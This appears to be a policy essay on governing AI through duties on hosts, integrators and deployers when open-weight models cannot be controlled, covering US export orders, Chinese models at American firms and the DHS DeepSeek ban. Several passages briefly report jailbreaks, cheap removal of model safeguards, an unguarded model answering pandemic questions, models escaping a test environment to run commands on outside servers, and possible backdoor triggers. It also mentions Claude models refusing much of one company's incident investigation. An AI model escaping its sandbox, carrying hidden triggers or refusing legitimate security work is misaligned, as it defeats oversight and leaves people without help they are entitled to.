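# Governing AI at the Point of Commercial Use When Model Access Cannot Be Controlled

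## Why control of model access fails, and where else a rule can apply

Regulation of AI at the point of commercial use places legal duties on companies that sell, buy or rely on what AI models produce. Two more familiar approaches regulate the organisation that builds a model or restrict who may have it. Both become hard to enforce when capable models circulate as files that anyone can copy, and when their developers are based in countries that will not enforce a foreign state's rules.

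### Weights, downloads and hosted models

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers and a fairly short program that computes with them. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, adjusts the numbers over weeks or months until the model gives useful answers. The finished numbers, called weights or parameters, encode what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's request into numbers, and uses the weights to calculate a reply, one word or piece of a word at a time. The resulting text, score or recommendation is the model's output. Anyone with the weights and a large enough machine can run the model offline, without the developer's help, for as long as they like.

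A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and customers reach it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The operator sees the requests, can refuse some of them, and can close an account or change the model overnight. A developer that publishes the weights gives all this up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight when the public can download its parameters, even if the developer keeps back the training data and code that would make it fully open source. It also notes that a developer can open a hosted model later but cannot close an open one.

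*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. If OpenAI deleted its own copy, all the others would still work.

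A firm that has a model's file may still lack the hardware to run it, because models differ enormously in size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on consumer hardware. By contrast, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. At one byte each, those parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of fast memory, which requires a rack of specialised processors that most firms would have to rent.

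### The June 2026 licence order

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. The directive required a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable had gone on general release only that week. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

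The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The administration lifted the restrictions within three weeks, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

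Within a few hours of receiving one letter, Anthropic had withdrawn a model that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. A state could hardly have more control over access, but the control was crude. The department's order was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too, because it required a nationality check that Anthropic did not have.

It also had no effect beyond Anthropic's servers. Lawfare notes that the day after the United States first applied export controls to a model, rather than to the chips that train it, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it. A letter to Z.ai could not switch off the downloaded copies. Weeks later, Brookings recounts, the American company Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its own systems with a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, after Claude models had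 refused much of the work.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) finds little in existing law that would let the US government forbid Americans to download an open-weight model. Export rules generally exclude software that its maker has already published. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign parties, limits what Americans may supply to a listed company, not what they download from it. The emergency-powers statute behind most US sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) also doubts that a download ban would be lawful and notes that every limit Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of Entity List designations after the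 White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no such listing had followed by mid-October.

### From Moonshot to the policyholder

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, points out that when a model's weights are open, several parties divide the decisions that the provider of a hosted model largely makes alone. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Suppose a software company in Chicago downloads K3 from a repository, adapts it with further training (fine-tuning) to assess insurance claims, and runs it on machines rented from an American cloud provider. It sells the tool to an insurer, whose staff use the tool's recommendations to accept or reject claims. The cloud provider is then the host, the Chicago company is the integrator, and the insurer is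 the deployer.

| Link in the chain | What it decides | Reach of US law |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, developer | Training, testing, publication, licence terms | Weak: the company is Chinese, so Washington can do little more than restrict its dealings with others |
| Repository | Which files it offers, what it shows about their origin | Strong if it is a US company, but only over its own copies |
| Cloud provider, host | Which models run on its machines, and for whom | Strong over providers with US business |
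| Software company, integrator | Fine-tuning, the data and tools the model can reach, which steps need human approval | Strong |
| Insurer, deployer | How far to rely on the output | Strong |
| Policyholder, customer | Almost nothing | Of little use: this is the person a rule would protect |

American law is easiest to apply in the lower half of the chain, where companies have addresses, bank accounts and contracts that a court can enforce. The Chicago company could remove the host from the chain by running K3 on its own servers, but it would lose the contractual protections and support that hosts may offer, which Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists among the reasons to use one. Or it could buy access to an offshore service, a hosted service whose operator has no company, staff or assets in the United States, which would leave only the buyers within easy reach. The Atlantic Council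 raises similar questions about whether a ban on Chinese models would cover a version that a US startup has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. A duty on the insurer avoids part of this problem, since it can apply whatever model the tool uses.

### The argument for regulating use

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, argues that harm depends on what people connect a model to. K3 can draft a newsletter or reject a sick person's claim, and a rule about the model file treats both uses alike. Buytaert makes the same point with a technical example. A model may generate a command that would delete a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions the product's builder has granted.

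The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in companies that rules on development would burden, compares models to hammers, since the law punishes the person who hits someone with a hammer and leaves the manufacture of hammers alone. The comparison doesn't settle whether to regulate development. States do regulate how companies make some products that are dangerous in almost any hands, such as explosives and medicines, and people disagree about whether the strongest models belong in that group.

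The practical argument is better. A rule on models needs a line that separates the dangerous ones, and lawmakers have mostly drawn it by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Gomes objects that the changes that matter most for safety cost almost nothing. Researchers removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A rule on the finished product may catch such a change, which no computation threshold will.

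Stout adds that restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in American courts. Licensing the release of weights also faces a free-speech objection, though the law is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all, but would still build constitutional protections into any licensing regime.

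A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. It recommends instead regulating the large developers as companies, much as US law treats banks and insurers. That could work for Anthropic or OpenAI, but Moonshot is in China, where US regulators would have the same trouble enforcing such rules as they would an order about the weights.

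### How much of access is really out of reach

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks people give up on controlling access too early. Someone who wants a forbidden model has to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not use it. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction remain a gap, and looks to cooperation with China to close it.

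For a model the size of K3 this is largely right. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the hosts that can serve them are few and easy to find. This is less true of smaller models. Someone running a compressed model on a laptop needs a host only for the download, and people can then share copies directly. Restriction may also lead people to hide their use. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Those employees were breaking a company policy and risked no prosecution, so the figure probably overstates how many firms would defy a statute, but it does suggest that some would.

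The claim that states cannot control access is therefore true only of possession, because a state can still make a model hard to obtain through legitimate businesses. A duty on hosts is already a rule about commercial use, since hosts sell access. According to Sharma, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing such a duty in the summer of 2026, in the form of an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy's proposal to require every model to meet US safety requirements before it enters the American market would also take effect mainly through companies that sell or host models.

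### Harms that involve no sale

A duty on integrators or deployers does not reach a private person who downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and attacks a hospital's network, because that person has not bought, sold or signed anything. Gomes concedes that liability in general gives companies a reason to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. An answer is a long way from a working virus, but a rule on commercial use would not have applied to the exchange.

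Criminal law applies to the attacker, but only after the fact and if the police can find them. That is reasonable for fraud but poor protection against a pandemic. Harm can also arise before a model has any users. Stout recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. No customer or product on sale was involved, so only duties on the developer would have applied in time.

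Buytaert, who favours open weights, would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to. Rules on commercial use are therefore best suited to harms that arise in the course of business, such as an insurer's wrongful refusals or a defective product. They do not change the case for controls on the most dangerous models.

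### Five questions for any such rule

A duty on companies can also fail, and to see how, it helps to ask whom the rule binds and what triggers the duty. The trigger can be a sale, an import, a government contract or mere reliance on an output. If it comes late, harm can occur before the duty applies.

Laws differ in what they accept as proof of compliance. Some accept a supplier's signed statement, while others require an independent audit or a conformity assessment, a check that a product must pass before anyone may sell it. Some use a rebuttable presumption, which treats a fact as true until the company disproves it. The type of proof matters for AI because a buyer cannot easily tell which base model a finished product was built from.

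Rules differ in whether a company must be at fault to be penalized. Under strict liability, a company is liable even if it neither knew of the breach nor acted carelessly. Other rules punish only companies that knew or were careless, which can reward a company for not asking its suppliers. Companies may escape the duty by moving a step of the work abroad, or by keeping a person nominally in charge of a decision that the software really makes.

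The June order bound only Anthropic, and access by any foreign person triggered it. To comply, Anthropic had to hold a licence or know every user's nationality, and it could do neither that evening. Violations carried the fines and prison terms of export law. A foreign customer could get around the order in a day by switching to GLM-5.2, which it did not cover.

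## US companies that build on Chinese open-weight models

Several large American companies were already running Chinese open-weight models when Z.ai published GLM-5.2. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to two of them, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In July they added DoorDash. On 20 November the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report that drew on company briefings, classified briefings and agency advisories (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

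US law does not prohibit private companies from using these models. The chairmen present the three companies as examples of a wider practice. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in roughly the first 20 pages that any of the three had broken a law.

### Qwen at Airbnb, 25 model families at DoorDash

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. US-based service providers run the machines. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" but did not explain how it measures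 this (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved 25 Chinese model families and made "non-trivial" use of each, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run it. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash's research lab had announced that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both beat the Anthropic models it had relied on before, at lower cost.

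These replies bear on the chairmen's main argument, a comparison with the Chinese telecoms makers Huawei and ZTE. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, they recall that the House intelligence committee warned about the two firms' equipment in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's estimate supports the comparison for one model but undercuts it for most of the others.

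The chairmen's argument about tracing is stronger. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

### Why spending data reveal little

Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said in May that the company was not a customer of Alibaba and gave no data to Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026). IANS reports that the committees accept that keeping the models on American servers makes a direct leak of user data to China much less likely.

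It also removes the usual evidence of use. A company that calls a hosted model such as Claude normally pays its developer by the token, a word or piece of a word, so the developer's revenue rises with use. Airbnb pays an American provider for computing, and Alibaba receives nothing. DoorDash's threshold guarantees a total of only $125,000 (25 families at $5,000 each). The true figure may be many times higher, but anyone searching for payments to Chinese developers would find none. A law triggered by a purchase from a Chinese company would therefore miss both firms.

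Other measures are incomplete in different ways. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, but one download can serve millions of customers or none. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers switch between models, Chinese models account for 60% of the tokens that US businesses use, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop by price, and its figures leave out models that companies run themselves. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

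Because the data are poor, claims about how many US companies build on Chinese models can be inflated. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) told the Commerce Secretary in July that nearly 80% of US startups do, but he seems to have left out a qualifier. eWeek attributes an 80% figure to a16z, and it covers only developers who already use open-source tools. In a survey by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, cited by the Atlantic Council, nearly half of founders said they used open-weight models to power their products. If both figures described the same firms, about 40% would be building on Chinese models, which is still a large share.

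### Cursor's Composer 2 and the Kimi licence

In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2 and said the model performed comparably to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the House committees, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

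Until then, Cursor customers had no easy way to learn this. Cotton's letter states that leading defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. A contractor that signed a statement in March that it used no Chinese AI could have been wrong without knowing it.

Moonshot's licence came closer than American law to requiring disclosure. The licence for Kimi K2, published in July 2025, was otherwise permissive but required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in their interface. Composer 2 came out four months before Kimi K3, so it was built on an earlier Kimi model. If that model carried the same condition, and if Anysphere had not agreed other terms with Moonshot or a host, Cursor's obligation to name the model would have depended on its revenue. But only Moonshot could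 have enforced the clause, and it had no duty to do so on behalf of Cursor's customers.

The K3 licence is stricter. It requires a company that sells access to models as a service, and whose total revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, to sign a "separate agreement" with Moonshot before commercial use, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. That covers large American hosts, whose customers might never see the terms. The committees take such licences as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to charge for the dependence they created. The licences also help regulators, because a host that signs with Moonshot enters a transaction that leaves records and that US law can forbid.

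### Five measures, none yet binding on users

In 2025 the Trump administration considered four ways of discouraging the use of Chinese models. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, and the ideas resurfaced. Reuters reported a fifth option in November.

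| Measure | Whom it would bind | What became of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of Chinese AI labs | Anyone who supplies a listed lab | Dropped in 2025 and threatened again in July 2026; Zhou found no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Security advisory about Chinese labs | Nobody, since it is advice | Dropped in 2025; three agencies issued one about distillation in September 2026 |
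| Executive order on hosting | US hosts of Chinese models, who would have to guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | Dropped in 2025; reportedly under discussion again in summer 2026; no order |
| Commerce Department supply-chain rules | US companies dealing in the technology the rules cover, most plausibly hosts | Commerce circulated drafts in summer 2025, and the administration dropped them |
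| Public disclosure of use | US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026; no published draft |

Placing a Chinese developer on the Entity List does not appear to cut off American access to its models, although an insider told Axios that it effectively would without a licence. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, but Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2 because a listing does not cover downloads. Cursor and Windsurf have also integrated Zhipu models. The threat of a listing may still deter cautious companies, and one Axios source expected such threats, together with procurement rules and public pressure, to achieve more than a ban.

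The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI did issue an advisory on 8 September 2026. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies said they aimed to raise awareness of campaigns against American AI companies, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* notes. The advisory dropped in 2025 would instead have discouraged companies such as Airbnb from adopting the models.

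Making hosts liable would affect Airbnb indirectly, because its American providers would be responsible for Qwen's security. No host could honestly guarantee the security of any large model, Chinese or American, so the order might have worked as a ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft is the only major provider to have claimed publicly that it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, and it leaves risk evaluation to the customer. A company could try to avoid the order by renting bare machines and running the model itself, since its cloud provider could then deny hosting the model.

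The Commerce Department could model a supply-chain rule for AI on either of two earlier actions. In June 2024 it prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. The department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles instead covers a category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. An AI rule like the first would name Moonshot, and one like the second would cover a class of models. Either could bar American companies from hosting the models or from sending requests to Chinese services.

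Treasury Secretary Bessent also threatened sanctions in July. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities in October, but over a former Google employee's theft of trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The five, a startup and investment entities, do not develop the models that Airbnb or DoorDash uses. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions as malicious and harmful to the companies' interests. It separately accused Washington of overstretching national security with an October order removing Chinese AI from federal civilian agencies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

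### The disclosure plan and "Know What Is Running"

The measure Reuters reported in November would require companies such as Airbnb to post on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed it as a way to discourage their use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Three people described the plan to Reuters, which could not establish whether it was gaining support or would go through formal rulemaking. By early December the administration had published no proposal.

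As described, the plan specifies only which companies it covers. It applies to companies that use Chinese models, but officials have not explained whether use includes evaluating a model, as DoorDash's engineers had done with models from several developers. It is also unclear when a model stops counting as Chinese. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, told Reuters reporters that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. The Reuters report does not mention a form of proof or a penalty. A company could also unknowingly fail to comply if it bought a finished product whose maker kept quiet about the base model. Anysphere, for example, did not disclose the base model of its product.

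The committees' report has a better answer to that last problem. One of the five headings for its 12 recommendations is "Know What Is Running", and two proposals fit that heading closely: a standard for establishing where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models behind a product and their origins. Anysphere knew it had built on Kimi, so complying with a duty to list the model would have taken almost no effort, and the defence contractor could have read the list before signing. But the list depends on the supplier's honesty unless someone can test a model's lineage technically.

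The chairmen would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to support American open-weight alternatives. The highest-ranked American model stood tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. They acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that companies choose Chinese models for competitive capability, lower cost and customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). A ban without a substitute would therefore raise costs for everyone it covers.

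### Protection, competition and tests

American companies responded to the talk of a ban in two letters. On 22 July Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies argued that losing access to models available abroad would entrench incumbents and act as a "tax on intelligence". Two days later 32 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Newsgd's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* summarises. By 27 July it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among them. The signatories asked Washington to support open-weight models in general, without singling out Chinese ones, and to avoid premature restrictions.

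Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Microsoft rents computing power to customers who use them, and the startups want cheap models. SpaceX, which later signed an industry letter, has bought Anysphere. Their claim about costs is still plausible. The startup Lindy told reporters that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek cut the cost of running its product by 90%.

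Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he asks for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He worries most about biology, where an attack might need only common materials and a defence could take years.

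Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that the distillation part of that programme may be protectionist, because it would remove Chinese open-weight models from the market over unproven allegations while American and French ones stayed. The article quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 probably had no part in training Kimi K3 because Fable went on general release in June and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. The article recommends that companies with real complaints about stolen intellectual property go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the US market. The September advisory's accusation is better evidenced than the one about Fable and K3, but it concerns how Chinese labs obtained their training data and does not show that Airbnb's use of Qwen harms anyone.

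The article proposes admitting any model, Chinese or American, that passes tests for cyberattack capability, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. China could hardly object to the principle, since it requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models for screening before offering them to the public in China. There are several American proposals for who would do the testing, including a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises stockbrokers and a network of vetted auditors under CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

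*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also starts from testing but expects no Chinese model to come close to passing, partly because it would measure more, including susceptibility to hijacking by hidden instructions and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. It proposes published evaluations, then voluntary standards that cloud providers and federal buyers would adopt, and finally supply-chain limits on models that fail. The choice of tests would therefore determine whether the market stayed open to Chinese models. CAISI would need about $60 million a year to test regularly.

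Either scheme would also be harder to apply to an open-weight model, because the version that passes may not be the version in use. According to the House report, testers reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3 and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Approval would therefore have to apply to the modified copy that a host or integrator sells, and a company that changed the model would need a new test. Withdrawing approval would stop sales but leave private copies running.

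### The First Amendment

A ban would face a free-speech challenge, and so might a duty to disclose. The First Amendment protects the right to publish information and to receive it, even from hostile states. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software is protected expression. An American who publishes an improved Qwen could rely on both rulings. However, Vagle considers the status of weights unclear, partly because nobody reads them as programmers read source code.

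The government's best reply is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court assumed that free speech was at stake when Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, but it upheld the law. It relied on the government's interest in preventing China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, which was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. That reasoning fits an app or offshore service that sends data to China, but it fits Airbnb's use of Qwen poorly because the model runs on American machines, which the committees accept greatly reduces the data risk.

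A test that failed a model for denying the Tiananmen Square massacre would face the strictest kind of judicial review, because it would penalise a viewpoint, however false. Officials would need a reason for restrictions that is unrelated to opinions, and security could be one. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts touched on topics sensitive for Beijing. That defect is serious in a coding tool like Cursor but minor in a tool that summarises complaints about holiday rentals. A rule limited to the uses where the defect matters would be easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese models.

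Disclosure requirements usually face a more lenient standard. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court in Washington has since decided two cases that resemble the Reuters plan. In *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture* (2014), it upheld labels stating the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014, reaffirmed 2015), it struck down a requirement that companies state, in reports and on their websites, that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that finance war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges objected that the government was making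 companies stigmatise themselves.

"Our support assistant uses Qwen, made by Alibaba" looks more like the meat label. But companies would have to post the statement on a website, reportedly to discourage use through what Reuters called a "name and shame" campaign, and a challenger could cite the minerals case against that requirement. The drafters could reduce this risk by prescribing neutral wording, placing it where customers encounter the product, and giving customers' own interest in the information as the purpose. The risk would also be lower if they wrote the duty into government contracts, since the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys.

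## The federal order removing DeepSeek from government systems

The government had already used that freedom against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems. The Federal Register, the government's official gazette, published the order on 20 October.

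### What agencies must do

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, "effective immediately after issuance of this Order". This includes approved-product lists and e-commerce sites. Agencies must also remove the DeepSeek products they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems or systems that handle the most closely guarded intelligence.

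An agency that wants to keep a product must write to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any other protections it could put in place. CISA then approves or refuses the request in writing. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication in the Federal Register, though it is unclear from the notice how DHS counts them. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a supplier that first learned of it from the Federal Register may have been too late to ask its customer to seek an exception.

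Most of the risks DHS cites concern DeepSeek's own service and app. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies broad access to private infrastructure, and users give the company personal information when they create an account. Outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. Only one of the cited risks clearly applies to a copy of the weights on an American server: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) discusses the order alongside American firms' complaints about distillation, but DHS did not rely on the agencies' September advisory on distillation, which came out more than six weeks after the order's date.

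### From the security council to the contractor

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the law grew out of the department's 2017 directive barring agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus software. It replaced improvised bans with a standing procedure.

The procedure starts when an agency or an outsider tells the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from several departments, that a supplier or product may threaten national security. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend a ban, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The supplier has 30 days to object. The Secretary of Homeland Security can turn a recommendation into an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for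 the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can then ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

An order of this kind binds agencies, and it reaches companies through contract clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has included in new solicitations since December 2023. Under the clause, a contractor may not supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract. It must check SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for new orders at least every three months. When a new order could affect its supply chain, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used the banned product. If it has, it must report this to the agency within three business days and describe its remedial steps within ten more. Subcontractors have most of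 the same duties.

A new order's prohibition applies to an existing contract only after the contracting officer adds it by amendment, though the duties to inquire and report apply in the meantime. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* merges more than a dozen security provisions and clauses into four, so a recent contract may impose these duties under a different clause number.

The weakest part is the definition of a reasonable inquiry. A contractor has to search only the information it already has, and the clause expressly does not require an audit. If Anysphere had built Composer 2 on DeepSeek instead of Kimi, a contractor using Cursor in March 2026 would have had nothing about it on file and could have passed the inquiry while using a banned model every day. A contractor that lies can lose its contract and pay triple damages under the False Claims Act. But that statute punishes only knowing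 or reckless falsehoods, so everyone further up the chain is protected if a supplier doesn't disclose the model.

### What counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

DHS did not define this phrase, and it has at least two plausible readings. The narrow reading covers products that contain or call a DeepSeek model. The broad reading also covers products whose makers used a DeepSeek model at any stage of the work, even if the products themselves don't contain or call one.

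| Product sold to a civilian agency | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Cited risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tool that sends requests to DeepSeek's own service | Banned | Banned | Data reaching China; flaws in the model |
| Document search tool that runs DeepSeek weights on US servers | Banned | Banned | Flaws in the model |
| Assistant whose maker trained its model on DeepSeek's answers | Allowed | Banned | Flaws that training passed on, if any |
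| Payroll program with some code from a DeepSeek model | Allowed | Banned | Flaws in the code, if nobody caught them |

The chat tool is easy to detect because network logs would show the requests. DHS probably meant the search tool, since an "implementation" of a model would ordinarily mean a running copy. Keeping the model on American machines removes most of the data risk, as it does for Airbnb's Qwen. The remaining risk is harder to assess. A weights file in the most common format holds only numbers, so it cannot carry an ordinary virus, but a developer could train a model to misbehave when a particular cue appears in its input.

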